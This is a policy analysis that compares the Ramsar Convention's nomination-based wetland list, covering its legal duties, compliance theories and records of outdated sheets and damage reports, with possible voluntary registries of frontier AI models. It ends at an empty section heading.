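# Voluntary Registries of Frontier AI Models and the Record of the Ramsar Wetlands List

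## The Ramsar list and registries of AI models: what is being compared

The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands is a treaty under which governments place wetlands of their own choosing on an international list and promise to look after them. Delegates adopted it in the Iranian city of Ramsar on 2 February 1971, and it came into force on 21 December 1975. In a voluntary registry of AI models, companies that build the most capable models would similarly list them, describe them and make promises about them, and a company that stayed out would break no law. Both are forms of nomination-based listing, in which the party responsible for a thing puts it forward and no outside body chooses. Governments have been adding to the wetland list for half a century, while AI developers have only begun to sign up to anything of the kind. The older list may therefore offer evidence about how the newer ones will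 fare, depending on what the two have in common besides their form.

### The convention and the people who run it

Governments wrote the treaty because wetlands were disappearing fast, and because many wetlands and many of the birds that use them cross borders. The treaty initially focused on birds, and its full title still ends "especially as Waterfowl Habitat", but its definition of a wetland is much wider. According to the Ramsar Convention Secretariat's handbook *An Introduction to the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands* (2016), the definition covers marshes, peatlands, rivers, lakes, rice paddies, reservoirs and coastal waters up to six metres deep at low tide. That depth limit probably reflects how far sea ducks dive for food.

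In 1999 the member states grouped their duties under three "pillars", according to IISD's *Summary report, 23–31 July 2025* (2025), an account of the latest conference by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Under the listing pillar, a state must list at least one wetland when it joins, must keep adding suitable ones, and undertakes to preserve the ecological character of each, meaning the components, processes and benefits that listing is meant to protect. Wise use applies to every wetland in the country, listed or not. The agreed definition, which RUSI, a British defence and security institute, quotes in a commentary, amounts to maintaining ecological character by managing whole ecosystems, within sustainable development. International cooperation means consulting other states about shared wetlands, shared rivers and migratory species. The Ramsar Convention Secretariat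 counts four commitments in its handbook because it puts nature reserves and training under a separate heading. A model registry would copy the listing duty, which is the one that leaves a public record of each site.

The members govern the convention through the Conference of the Contracting Parties (COP), which meets every three years and last met at Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, in July 2025. The next conference will be in Panama in 2028, according to the Ramsar Convention Secretariat's *Message from the Secretary General* (2026). Between conferences, an elected Standing Committee supervises the work, normally meeting once a year, and a panel of scientists advises. The Secretariat handles daily business from Gland, Switzerland, where the International Union for Conservation of Nature houses it and legally employs its staff. The Secretariat is small, with 22 posts in 2016 on a core budget of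 about five million Swiss francs a year. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, keeps the official text and receives notices of joining and leaving, but the convention is outside the UN system. In each country, one government agency, the Administrative Authority, deals with the Secretariat and has the main responsibility for applying the treaty. None of these bodies can impose a penalty on a member.

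Membership is voluntary too, and Russia recently left. Up to 2016, the members settled every matter of substance by consensus. In 2022, a majority passed a resolution on the damage that Russia's aggression had done to wetlands in Ukraine. At the 2025 conference, before delegates reached a proposal to extend that resolution, Russia announced its withdrawal, calling the convention politicised. The withdrawal took effect on 21 December 2025, four months after UNESCO received the formal notice, and left 172 members, according to the Ramsar Convention Secretariat's *Denunciation of the Convention by the Russian Federation* (2025).

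### How a wetland gets onto the list

The Ramsar Convention Secretariat (2007) describes designation, a state's act of placing one of its wetlands on the list, as an administrative decision by the appropriate government agency. Parliament need not ratify it, and the site need not already have legal protection. The wetland must meet at least one of nine criteria, such as being a rare or representative example of its type, regularly supporting 20,000 or more waterbirds, or regularly supporting 1% of the individuals in a population of one waterbird species. The government decides when to list a qualifying wetland and, in practice, which ones to list first.

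Officials then fill in the Ramsar Information Sheet, a standard form covering the site's area, wetland types, legal jurisdiction, wildlife, land uses, threats and conservation measures, and the criteria the government believes the site meets. They submit it online with a map, a digital boundary file and a letter stating that the government designates the site.

*Report of the process undertaken by the Secretariat to include a site* (Ramsar Convention Secretariat, 2023) describes how the Secretariat reviews the information sheet a government submits for a wetland. Regional staff check that the boundaries lie wholly inside the country, that the government has applied the criteria correctly, and that the details are consistent throughout the sheet. They send back questions and suggested changes, and the government must approve the revised sheet. A senior regional adviser signs it off, followed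 by the Deputy Secretary General and then the Secretary General. Once all three have signed, the Secretariat adds the site to the list, publishes its details, notifies the other members, and writes to the national authority and the site's manager. Staff work only from documents and do not visit the wetland as part of the review. A state that is just joining need supply only a name and a map with precise boundaries for its first site. All governments are supposed to send an updated sheet at least every six years, and updates go through the same review.

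The Secretariat can delay a poor entry, but it cannot list a wetland that no government has put forward. Listing can also come long after designation. The United Kingdom designated Dungeness, Romney Marsh and Rye Bay on 30 March 2016, but the Ramsar Convention Secretariat's *Report of the Secretariat pursuant to Article 8.2* (2025) includes the site among those newly listed between July 2022 and March 2025.

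The same document illustrates how far the list depends on national choice. Of the 97 sites that joined in that period, 40 were Indian and 18 Chinese. Twenty-one other countries supplied the remaining 39, and about 150 members added none. The new sites ranged from a 2.26-hectare wetland in South Korea to an inland delta in Sudan of more than 946,000 hectares. In October 2026 India's environment minister announced two more, Sukhna Lake in Chandigarh and Sauj Jheel in Uttar Pradesh, which brought the country's total to 103, according to Xinhua's *India's Ramsar sites tally reaches 103* (2026). These numbers reflect which governments were actively designating sites and should not be taken to show where the world's important unlisted wetlands are.

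### Frontier models, weights and registries

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running text, images or other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

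A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but each scheme draws the line differently. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26. A model can also drop behind the frontier without changing, because competitors have released better ones, whereas a marsh with 20,000 birds still qualifies for the Ramsar List when other marshes gain birds.

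Developers release models in two broad ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can alter, restrict or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, such as those that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published. Users can then make derivative models by training the original further, compressing it or merging it with another, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A registry entry therefore describes something the developer still controls if the model is closed, but a file as it was on the day of release if the weights are open.

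At its simplest a registry entry identifies the developer, the model, the version and the release date. Depending on the scheme it might also cover the computing power that went into training, the tests the developer ran, the safeguards it put in place and the way outsiders can get access. The list may be public, or only a government may see it. (Software engineers also use "model registry" for a company's in-house catalogue of its own model versions, which is a different thing.)

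Registries differ from tests, audits and licences, though people often confuse them. In a test, someone measures what a model does under set conditions, such as whether it will help a user make a weapon. In an audit, an outsider examines whether the developer has done what it claims. A licence is a permission the developer needs before it may go ahead. For a wetland, the equivalents are a count of the birds, a visit by independent inspectors, and a building permit for the land next to the marsh. The Ramsar information sheet is a government's description of its own site, which Secretariat staff have checked for completeness and consistency. An entry in a voluntary registry of models would likewise be the developer's own account, and its reliability would depend largely on how well it was checked.

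No treaty creates a registry of frontier AI models, as far as public records up to December 2026 show. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it does not create a list of models. The comparison therefore has to use the nearest voluntary schemes, which are commitments that companies have signed, codes of practice they have joined, and reports they publish or file about their models. The match with the Ramsar list is loose, because many of these schemes list companies or documents, and no state is responsible for an entry as it is for a wetland.

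### Four tests for a list

Four tests apply equally well to a list of wetlands and a list of AI models, and they are worth keeping separate because a list can pass one and fail another.

A list has good coverage if it includes what should be on it. In March 2025 the Ramsar list held 2,535 sites covering about 258 million hectares, roughly 18% of the 1.4 billion hectares of wetland that remain worldwide according to the Ramsar Convention's *Global Wetland Outlook 2025* (2025). That percentage is a poor measure of coverage because many wetlands meet none of the listing criteria, and nobody has counted those that do. Losses are easier to see. According to *Conflict at COPs*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Russia's exit took 35 listed wetlands covering 10.3 million hectares out of the treaty's reach. That is about 4% of the listed area. A model registry would have a coverage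 problem if a developer entered the models it sells but left out a stronger one that it used only inside the company.

Currency is whether the entries are up to date. In March 2025, information was out of date for 74% of Ramsar sites. AI models change far faster than wetlands, and a developer may update a closed model several times a year under the same name. A registry entry not updated since launch could then describe a system that customers no longer use.

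Follow-through is whether the party that made the promises carries them out. For a state, this means the domestic laws, budgets, management and enforcement behind a listing. At Lake Srebarna, a listed site beside the Danube in Bulgaria, follow-through first failed and later improved. Water abstraction and farm chemicals had degraded the lake by the late twentieth century. Two experts who visited in 1992 advised better links between the lake and the river and a proper management plan, and a mission in 2001 confirmed that the lake had improved, according to the Ramsar Convention Secretariat. If an AI developer's entry promises testing by outsiders before release, checking follow-through means finding out whether the testers got access in time and whether the company would have waited for their results.

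Effect, the hardest of the four, is whether outcomes differ from what would have happened without the list. The Secretariat credits the convention with saving Fujimae, a tidal flat near Nagoya in Japan, where the city gave up a plan for a rubbish dump in 2001 as it joined the push to designate the site. But the city changed its mind before the flat was listed. Perhaps the prospect of listing persuaded it, or perhaps a campaign strong enough to win designation would have stopped the dump anyway. Similarly, if members of an AI registry turned out to test their models more thoroughly than non-members, the reason might be that careful developers are more likely to join. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the things on a list differed from those left off it before listing.

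### When one record can predict another

The Ramsar list and registries of AI models are both voluntary, and both depend on the party with the most to lose from an unflattering entry. These similarities are a reason to compare them, but similar regimes can still turn out quite differently. The Ramsar record helps predict the outcome of AI registries only where the causes that produced it also operate among AI developers.

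One possible reason that Ramsar information sheets go out of date is that a government loses nothing by letting a sheet lapse, while a new site brings publicity and perhaps funding. A developer would probably face much the same incentives, with a launch to announce and little to gain from correcting last year's entry. If this explanation is right, the wetland record suggests that entries in model registries would go out of date too.

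Other causes of outdated Ramsar information would apply less well to a model registry. Some governments lack the technical capacity to produce digital boundary files, and the Secretariat has started a programme to make the files for them. A company that can train a frontier model surely has the capacity to complete a registry form. Some sites lie in disputed territory, and IISD reports that disputes over maps held up the 2025 talks on reforming the information sheets. Models have no borders, so a registry would not face this problem. The Secretariat also has a backlog. For 564 of the 1,872 sites with outdated information, governments had already submitted new sheets and the Secretariat was still reviewing them. A model registry would have the same problem only if its founders gave it too few staff.

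The 74% figure could therefore support quite different forecasts, depending on how much of it each cause explains. Conversely, some things that will shape a model registry have no counterpart in fifty years of listing wetlands, above all how easily anyone can copy a file of weights and take it to another country.

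## What the treaty requires, and what theories of compliance predict

Governments neglect some of the wetlands they list partly because the treaty requires less of them than the phrase "protected wetland" suggests. Scholars disagree about the other causes. Some blame vague rules and weak administration, and recommend helping governments comply. Others suspect that governments mostly promise what they already planned to do, and expect more demanding promises to fail unless someone punishes those who break them. If weak administration is the main cause, AI companies should do better than governments have, because they have skilled staff. But a voluntary registry would have the same weakness as the treaty if the lack of penalties is to blame.

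### Which words bind

Lawyers normally read "shall" in a treaty as a duty and "should" as advice. The Ramsar text uses both, and phrases such as "as far as possible" soften several of the duties. The quotations in this table come from the amended text of the *Convention on Wetlands of International Importance especially as Waterfowl Habitat* on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties.

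| Article | What a government must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, listing | "shall designate suitable wetlands" | Which sites are suitable, and how many to list beyond the compulsory first one |
| 2.5, changing the list | Inform the Secretariat of any change "at the earliest possible time" | Whether "urgent national interests" justify deleting or shrinking a site |
| 3.1, conservation | Plan "so as to promote the conservation" of listed wetlands | What promoting conservation involves |
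| 3.2, reporting | Arrange to learn of human-caused change in its listed sites, and pass the information on "without delay" | How to monitor the sites, and how to respond |
| 4.2, compensation | Nothing definite: it "should as far as possible compensate" for a deletion or reduction | Whether to compensate, and how much |
| 6.3, recommendations | Ensure that wetland managers know of the conference's recommendations and consider them | Whether to follow them |

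Because Article 2.1 sets no number or deadline, it is hard to show that a government has broken the treaty by listing too little. The text also makes it easy to take a site off the list, since it does not define the urgent national interests that permit removal and requires neither approval nor advance notice. Bowman (1995), in *The Ramsar Convention Comes of Age*, called this a potentially serious loophole, since governments would in practice judge their own urgency. Bowman suggested a notice period, which would give other members time to change a government's mind without overriding it. The compensation clause suggests creating a new nature reserve, which need not go on the list, so the list could shrink even if the government compensated in full.

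The hardest legal question is whether a government breaks the treaty by letting a listed wetland decline. The words "as far as possible" in Article 3.1 apply to the wise use of wetlands in general, not to the conservation of listed ones. Bowman concludes that the duty towards listed sites is absolute, but it is only a duty to "promote" conservation. The lawyer Simon Lyster held that the treaty does not legally oblige governments to protect their listed sites or to ban activities that would damage them. But a senior Ramsar official seemed to tell the 1984 conference that the articles together imply a duty to avoid changes in ecological character.

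Bowman's own reading, which falls between these, is that a government must at least not cause a site to lose the features that qualified it for the list. The best argument for this is that a government would hardly need the right in Article 2.5 to delete a site in its urgent interest if listing the site had committed it to nothing. This reading still allows a lot of damage. A marsh that qualified because it held 60,000 waterbirds could lose half of them and still pass the threshold of 20,000.

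Article 3.2 is much clearer, but it only requires governments to report changes at listed sites. A government meets this duty if it promptly reports that irrigation is drying up a listed lake, even if it does nothing to stop the loss. The Secretariat must then notify the other members and arrange for them to discuss the matter at the next conference. According to Bowman, most governments in the early decades preferred to mention such changes in their national reports to the conference, which meets every three years. The treaty does not require those reports, and it requires governments to report changes without delay.

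The conference can respond with a recommendation about a particular site. In 1987 it urged Jordan to assess the damage from pumping water from the Azraq oasis to Amman, and suggested cutting the pumping by at least half until the assessment was complete. Article 6.3 required Jordan to make sure that the people managing its wetlands knew of this advice and took it into account.

No article of the treaty provides a way to settle disputes. Members considered adding one but dropped the idea in 1987, according to Watson's law thesis, *The Ramsar Convention in the Face of Climate Change* (Flinders University, Australia, 2025). States can still go to court if another agreement allows it. Costa Rica sued Nicaragua in 2010, partly over harm to a listed wetland, and the International Court of Justice could hear the case under a regional treaty and a declaration by Nicaragua. The court awarded Costa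 Rica US$120,000 for lost ecosystem services and US$2,708 for restoring the wetland. It based the award on Nicaragua's unlawful activities on Costa Rican territory, so the case does not show a court penalising a state for neglecting its own listed site.

### Why the Montreux Record and advisory missions need consent

In 1990 the conference created two procedures for sites in trouble, including the Montreux Record, a register of listed wetlands whose ecological character has changed, is changing or is likely to change for the worse. A government can ask to add one of its own sites. Conservation groups and others can also alert the Secretariat, which then asks the government whether the site should be added.

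Under the Ramsar Convention's *Guidelines for operation of the Montreux Record* (1996), the Secretariat then sends the government a short, voluntary questionnaire, normally due back within three months. If the government agrees, the Secretariat forwards the answers to the convention's scientific panel, and then discusses the panel's advice with the government. A site can enter the Record only with the government's approval, and the government also makes the final decision on whether to remove it, after considering the panel's advice.

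The other procedure is the Ramsar Advisory Mission, in which a team of two or more experts visits a threatened site and recommends what to do. The government requests the visit and later reviews the team's draft report, according to the Ramsar Convention's *Ramsar Advisory Missions*. Under the Convention's *Resolution XIII.11 Ramsar Advisory Missions* (2018), the report becomes public once the government has had an opportunity to approve it. According to the same resolution, the core budget has included no money for missions since 1999, so each one depends on finding funds elsewhere. The Convention on Wetlands (2025) terms of reference for a mission to Veracruz, Mexico, describe the procedure as technical assistance, on which a member "may request advice".

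The procedure requires consent for legal and political reasons. The conference can only discuss and recommend, so it could not create a procedure that governments must accept, and few governments welcome outside interference in how they use their land and water. Missions also need consent because experts cannot tour a site or question officials if the government refuses them entry.

Bowman did not think the consent rule was a great weakness, because adding a site to the Record was more likely to bring help than blame. The early evidence was mixed. In 1993 the United States had no objection to including the Everglades, though it could expect no financial aid. Japan resisted campaigners who wanted Lake Utonai included, and said there was no evidence of change there. Watson reports that Australia would consider the Record only if it needed international assistance to deal with change at a site.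 That policy makes sense if the Record is a request for help, but it also means that a damaged site in a rich country may never be added.

Neither procedure amounts to a compliance mechanism. An outsider cannot use either to establish a breach, and nothing happens to a government that declines.

### Two treaties with more power over their members

The World Heritage Convention, which UNESCO adopted in 1972, also relies on states to nominate their own sites, but a committee of 21 member states decides whether to list them. Watson explains that the committee can place a site on a separate List of World Heritage in Danger without the consent of the country's government. In exceptional cases it can remove a site from the World Heritage List altogether, and the country may lose prestige, tourists and funding as a result.

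The committee has removed three sites: an oryx sanctuary in Oman in 2007, the Elbe valley at Dresden in 2009 and Liverpool's historic docks in 2021. The Dresden authorities went ahead with a new road bridge although they knew they would probably lose the title. The threat of removal therefore will not stop a government that values a project more than the status.

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, can use trade as a penalty. If a country persistently fails to comply and shows no intention of complying, a committee of member states can recommend that all the others suspend trade with it in some or all of the species the treaty covers. The recommendation is not binding, but governments can act on it at their own borders, and the country's exporters then lose those markets. Ramsar has no comparable penalty, because wetlands are not traded across borders and draining one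 requires no permit from abroad.

### Governments that fail without meaning to

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue for helping states comply with treaties rather than punishing them for violations. They assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They acknowledge that neither this assumption nor the opposite one, that states keep their word only while it suits them, can be proved, but they find theirs plausible. Officials do not constantly reconsider whether each treaty is worth keeping, and bureaucracies normally follow the rules as a matter of routine. Governments also help to write the treaties they join, so the terms usually fit their interests to some degree. And officials, like other people, feel that they ought to obey the law.

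Chayes and Chayes usually attribute a state's failure to comply with a treaty to one of three causes. The rule may be ambiguous, so that a government can honestly believe it has complied. The government may lack the capacity to do what it promised, particularly where the treaty is aimed at private behaviour. A state can stop its own nuclear tests, but to cut air pollution it must write regulations, pay inspectors and change what factories and drivers do. Or the change may take time, in which case compliance measured in the early years will be misleading.

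All three could apply to wetlands. "Promote the conservation" is not a precise standard, and farmers, cities and water companies do much of the damage. A lake may take decades to recover after its government begins to act. The ozone treaty offers a parallel for out-of-date records. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals that destroy ozone. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries, which for the most part could not report fully without technical help.

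Chayes and Chayes do not expect perfect compliance either. They compare treaties to an American highway where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police accept it. In their view, late reports are often "technical" lapses because reporting is not central to the bargain. That explanation fits Ramsar poorly, because telling other members when a listed wetland changes is one of the few things the treaty clearly obliges a member to do.

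If failures to comply are mostly honest, sanctions make little sense. They are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful value. Better remedies are clearer rules, money, technical advice and enough openness to reveal problems. Ramsar follows this approach almost purely, and Bowman counted it a strength that the convention had chosen "the carrot rather than the stick".

### Promises that cost nothing

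Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties, and do so with little enforcement. They object to what the managerial school, their name for Chayes and Chayes and others, infers from this. States choose which treaties to make, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore show only that states made promises that were easy to keep.

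They illustrate the point with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and to fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The players make equally few mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also knows how hard the pieces were.

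Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it makes states change their behaviour, compared with how they would have acted if there had been no treaty. They admit that any estimate of depth is crude, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. They use a simple model of trade to argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

In one model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally. Either can cheat for a while by keeping its own tariff high while benefiting from the other's low one. The other country then retaliates by abandoning the deal for a set time. Cheating is not worthwhile if the losses during retaliation at least equal the initial gain. As the agreed cut gets bigger, however, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the deal. With the values that Downs and colleagues chose, two periods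 of retaliation are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain cuts of more than about 37%.

The model does not carry over neatly to wetlands. A country that drains its own marsh mostly harms itself and some migratory birds, and its neighbours would gain nothing by draining theirs in return. Any penalty would have to take another form, such as the loss of status possible under the World Heritage Convention. The argument about easy promises still applies, and Ramsar's history gives it some support. Bowman recounts that, well before the 1971 conference, it was clear that states would refuse any treaty that limited their rights over their own natural resources, which ruled out a ban on damaging wetlands backed by sanctions.

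Chayes and Chayes had partly answered this objection in advance. They concede that negotiators often settle for the least that everyone can accept, but say that serious cooperation may begin there. The ozone treaties are their best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation and research. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out entirely. Chayes and Chayes also argue that negotiating a treaty can change what a state thinks its interests are. If so, what it "would have done anyway" is not a fixed baseline for measuring depth.

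Downs and colleagues see some value in shallow treaties, but they see "precious little evidence" that states can move to much more demanding agreements without better enforcement. The ozone case does not settle whether better enforcement is necessary, because the Montreal Protocol both offered poor countries money and restricted trade with states that stayed out.

Ramsar's own development offers mixed evidence. The members defined wise use in 1987 and have since added detailed guidance. Bowman thought the vague original wording had helped by leaving them free to adopt newer ideas about conservation. But the duties in Articles 3 and 4 have remained soft. The amendments of the 1980s dealt with procedure and money, and in 1987 the members also abandoned the dispute clause.

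Both theories can be partly true. The political scientist Simmons notes in a review of the field that scholars who stress shared norms seldom deny that pressure can help spread them. One government may neglect a site because it has no money, and another because it values a port more than a mudflat.

### Three wetlands and one government

For example, a government might have three wetlands that qualify for the list, each of which would bring it prestige worth 2, in arbitrary units, if listed. Site A is already fully protected, so keeping a promise about it adds no burden. Protecting site C would impose a burden of 1, and protecting site B, where farmers want the water, would impose a burden of 5. Without enforcement, the government gets the prestige whether or not it looks after the site. With enforcement, it loses the prestige and some reputation if it neglects a listed site.

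| Site | Cost of protection | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Listed, protected as before | Listed, protected as before |
| C | 1 | Listed, still unprotected | Listed, newly protected |
| B | 5 | Listed, still unprotected | Not listed, still unprotected |

Without enforcement, the government lists all three sites, collects 6 units of prestige and changes nothing at the sites. With enforcement, it lists A and C, which still leave it better off by 2 and 1, and avoids B, which would leave it worse off by 3. Enforcement therefore produces a shorter list that does more good.

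The example also shows how a simple comparison of listed and unlisted sites can overstate the list's effect. Under enforcement, both listed sites are protected and the only unlisted site is not, so the comparison would credit the list with protecting two sites. It protected only one, because A was already safe. This is the selection effect, and measuring it in real wetlands takes careful statistical work. Site B, which most needs protection, gets none from the list in either case, because no government gives up 5 to keep something worth 2.

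Chayes and Chayes would object that this government does not care about keeping its promises. Suppose that breaking one carries a penalty of 1.5, in embarrassment or in its officials' discomfort at ignoring a legal duty. The government would then protect C without enforcement, since neglecting C would gain it only 1. It would still list B and neglect it, accepting the embarrassment for the sake of the prestige. But a grant of 4 towards protecting B would reduce the government's own cost to 1, so it would protect B too. The grant works because the government already cares somewhat about keeping its word. If it did not care at all, it would still neglect B to avoid paying the remaining 1.

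### What each theory predicts for the four tests

Chayes and Chayes would expect gaps in coverage mainly where governments lack surveys, staff or money, and would expect outside help to fill them. Downs and colleagues would expect a government to leave out wetlands that are expensive to protect if listing carries real consequences. If listing carries none, the government may list generously, so a long list would be weak evidence of commitment.

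Both theories predict out-of-date entries in a system like Ramsar's, but they predict different patterns. If capacity is the problem, poor countries should have the oldest information, and support with mapping and data should bring it up to date. If countries are late because they lose nothing by it, rich countries should be late too, and reports of damage should arrive more slowly than announcements of new sites.

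Sites where protection requires a large sacrifice are the best test of whether governments follow through. Chayes and Chayes would expect governments to do better at these sites over time, as the rules become clearer and funding arrives. Downs and colleagues would expect governments to keep the promises that require little sacrifice and break the others, however much advice they receive, until they face a penalty for neglect. A national court or angry voters could impose that penalty even if the treaty does not.

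Chayes and Chayes would predict a modest benefit from the treaty that grows with time and is largest where a willing but poor government receives help. Downs and colleagues would predict that listed wetlands look healthier than unlisted ones, but that most of the difference disappears once researchers compare sites that were equally easy to protect.

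## What the convention's own records show after listing

The convention's own records allow a rough check on whether governments fall behind on their paperwork because they lack staff and money or because they lose nothing by it. Most of the figures come from two documents the Secretariat prepared for the July 2025 conference at Victoria Falls. One covers the list from July 2022 to 26 March 2025. The other, the Convention on Wetlands' *Report of the Secretary General on the implementation of the Convention* (2025), summarises what governments say they have done.

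### A growing list with unknown gaps

Governments added 97 sites to the list between July 2022 and March 2025. In that time, no government deleted a site or reduced its boundaries, although the treaty makes both easy. Seven sites grew, including Nordre Tyrifjord in Norway, which went from 322 hectares to more than 1,100.

Growth has slowed, however. Governments added about 34 million hectares between the conferences of 2015 and 2018, another 12 million by the 2022 conference, and another 3 million by March 2025.

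This does not settle whether the list has good coverage, because most governments do not know which wetlands they have left out. Of the 112 that answered the survey, 47% had a national wetland inventory, and 30% could not give the area of their wetlands. Only 39% had a strategy for choosing further sites. Africa has 43% of the listed area, but only a third of the African governments that replied had an inventory.

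Members have also tried to list more wetlands of underrepresented types. Since the mid-2010s the number of listed sites with peatland has risen from 564 to 880, and the number with mangroves from 280 to 317. The number with shellfish reefs apparently fell from 99 to 11, but the Secretariat suspects that the 99 was a mistake. These counts depend on how officials filled in the forms and how someone later added up the entries.

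### Which countries have out-of-date sheets

In March 2025, 74% of sites had out-of-date sheets. To keep every sheet within the six-year limit, governments and the Secretariat would have to renew about 420 a year. The Secretariat published updates for 314 sites in just under three years, or about 115 a year, and at that rate it would need 22 years to go through the list once. The number of sites with sheets more than 18 years old rose from 185 in 2014 to 981 by 2025.

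The Ramsar Convention Secretariat breaks the backlog down by country, which makes it possible to test the two explanations.

| Country | Listed sites | Out of date, no new sheet submitted | Out of date, new sheet under review | Confirmed damage files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 176 | 153 | 4 | 3 |
| Canada | 37 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
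| Norway | 63 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Kenya | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ghana | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lack of capacity cannot be the main reason that sheets are outdated in Sweden or Portugal. Those two countries, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, Japan and the United States together have a fifth of all listed sites but a third of the 1,308 for which governments have submitted no new sheet. Kenya and Ghana have far less money but no outdated sheets, though they have far fewer sites to keep up. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies would keep registry entries current simply because they have skilled staff.

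Capacity seems to matter more for the sites with the worst records. The Secretariat has never received a sheet, or has never received an adequate map, for 28 sites in 14 countries. Six of them are in Pakistan, and five are in Tajikistan, which has no other listed sites. But the group also includes a stretch of the lower Oder valley that Germany listed in 1978. There were 40 such sites before the 2022 conference, so governments have filled some of these gaps.

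The 74% figure needs care because a site can still count as outdated after its government has sent a new sheet. Canada had sent new sheets for 35 of its 36 outdated sites, and they were waiting for the Secretariat's review. A working group of members recommended simplifying that review before the 2025 conference, with fewer steps and a rough timetable for each, according to the Convention on Wetlands (2024).

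An old sheet also doesn't prove that a wetland is damaged. A marsh that an official described in 2005 may have hardly changed since or may have dried out, and a reader of the list cannot tell which. Satellite images could help, but 39% of sites have no digital boundary file to show where on the image to look.

### Who reports damage

The Secretariat opens an Article 3.2 file when a government reports, or confirms someone else's report, that human activity has harmed a listed wetland or is likely to. It counted 185 of these files for the period, and 177 were still open at the end.

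Thirty-five files were new, and they came from only five countries. Ukraine filed 31 of them, all dated 10 March 2023, about damage or threats from Russia's invasion. They describe significant changes at 16 sites and possible changes at 15, matching RUSI's counts of sites occupied or damaged and sites at risk. The other four came from Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa. New Zealand reported that the water at Whangamarino had lost most of its oxygen and that botulism had killed more than 1,500 birds. South Africa confirmed that water use by farms had virtually destroyed Verlorenvlei.

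Apart from Ukraine, the convention's members together reported or confirmed four new cases of damage in almost three years, while they listed 97 new sites. One would expect this if governments gain from announcing sites but not from reporting harm. Ukraine had a reason to report damage because an invader had caused it, not Ukraine's own neglect.

In the survey, 79% of governments said they had some way of learning about damage to their listed sites, but only 19% said they reported every case. Some of the others may have had nothing to report.

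Third parties, such as conservation groups, supply much of the missing information. They were the first to report about a third of the 185 cases, including all seven in Greece and all six in Spain. The Secretariat also lists 74 files on reports that governments have not confirmed. It warns that being on this second list is not proof of a problem, and it has since closed more than a dozen of the files. For example, it closed the file on Moreton Bay in Australia after the authorities refused permission for the harbour development that prompted the report.

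Russia accounted for eight of the unconfirmed files, mostly about oil, gas and other construction. They were opened between 2007 and 2012, and Russia had answered none of them. All 35 of its information sheets were also out of date. Its departure in December 2025 therefore improves the statistics slightly, because 35 fewer sites need new sheets even though none of those sheets was updated. Kommersant's *МИД России назвал причины выхода из Рамсарской конвенции о болотах* (2026) reports that Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, said in October 2026 that Russia had left because Western countries were using the convention to put pressure on Moscow.

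### Why the damage figures mislead

Confirmed and unconfirmed files together rose from 207 to 259 between the 2022 and 2025 conferences, an increase of 25%. Without Ukraine's wartime files, the increase is about 10%. Even this smaller increase may not mean more wetlands are in trouble, because governments have become slightly more willing to confirm what outsiders report. The total also counts some wetlands twice, such as Sambhar Lake in India, which has one file for the mass death of waterbirds in 2019 and another for illegal salt extraction.

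Comparisons between countries are more misleading. Norway has ten confirmed files and Sweden has none, but this does not show that Sweden looks after its wetlands better. Nearly all of Norway's sheets are current, while all of Sweden's are out of date. Norway also accounts for six of the eight files that closed in the period, which suggests that its officials follow cases through. Swedish wetlands may well be in good condition, but the record cannot show it. Any list that relies on self-reporting will make frank members look worse than silent ones, and a registry that asked AI developers to report safety incidents would have the same problem.

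A lack of updates is also hard to interpret for open files. The Secretariat has received no update since 2019 on half of them (88), and none since 2023 on another 35. One of the 88 concerns the Everglades, though the Secretariat notes that the United States is actively addressing the problem there. Jordan's file on the Azraq oasis has been open since 1990 and records only that the oasis is drying out and that the Secretariat is awaiting news.

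### Little use of the Montreux Record

The Montreux Record, which lists sites in trouble, included 46 of the 185 cases. Governments neither added nor removed any sites between July 2022 and March 2025, and only one site has left the Record in the last three periods between conferences. None of the 31 Ukrainian sites was added to it, even though Ukraine was willing to report the damage.

Because the Record changes so little, an entry is weak evidence of a site's present condition. Lake Srebarna in Bulgaria is still on the Record more than twenty years after visiting experts confirmed that it had improved. India has asked the Secretariat to remove Keoladeo National Park, which was added in 1990 because it lacked water.

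Advisory missions were also few. Experts visited four places in the period: the lake that Austria shares with Hungary, two lakes in Bolivia, a group of coastal wetlands in Benin and an estuary in Sierra Leone. Another nine requests from seven countries were outstanding, some dating from 2013. In Guinea, where mining threatens six listed sites in the upper Niger basin, the Secretariat had prepared a mission but was waiting for the government to confirm it.

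These numbers are good evidence that governments seldom use the procedures. They are poor evidence of how many wetlands need them.

### How governments rate themselves

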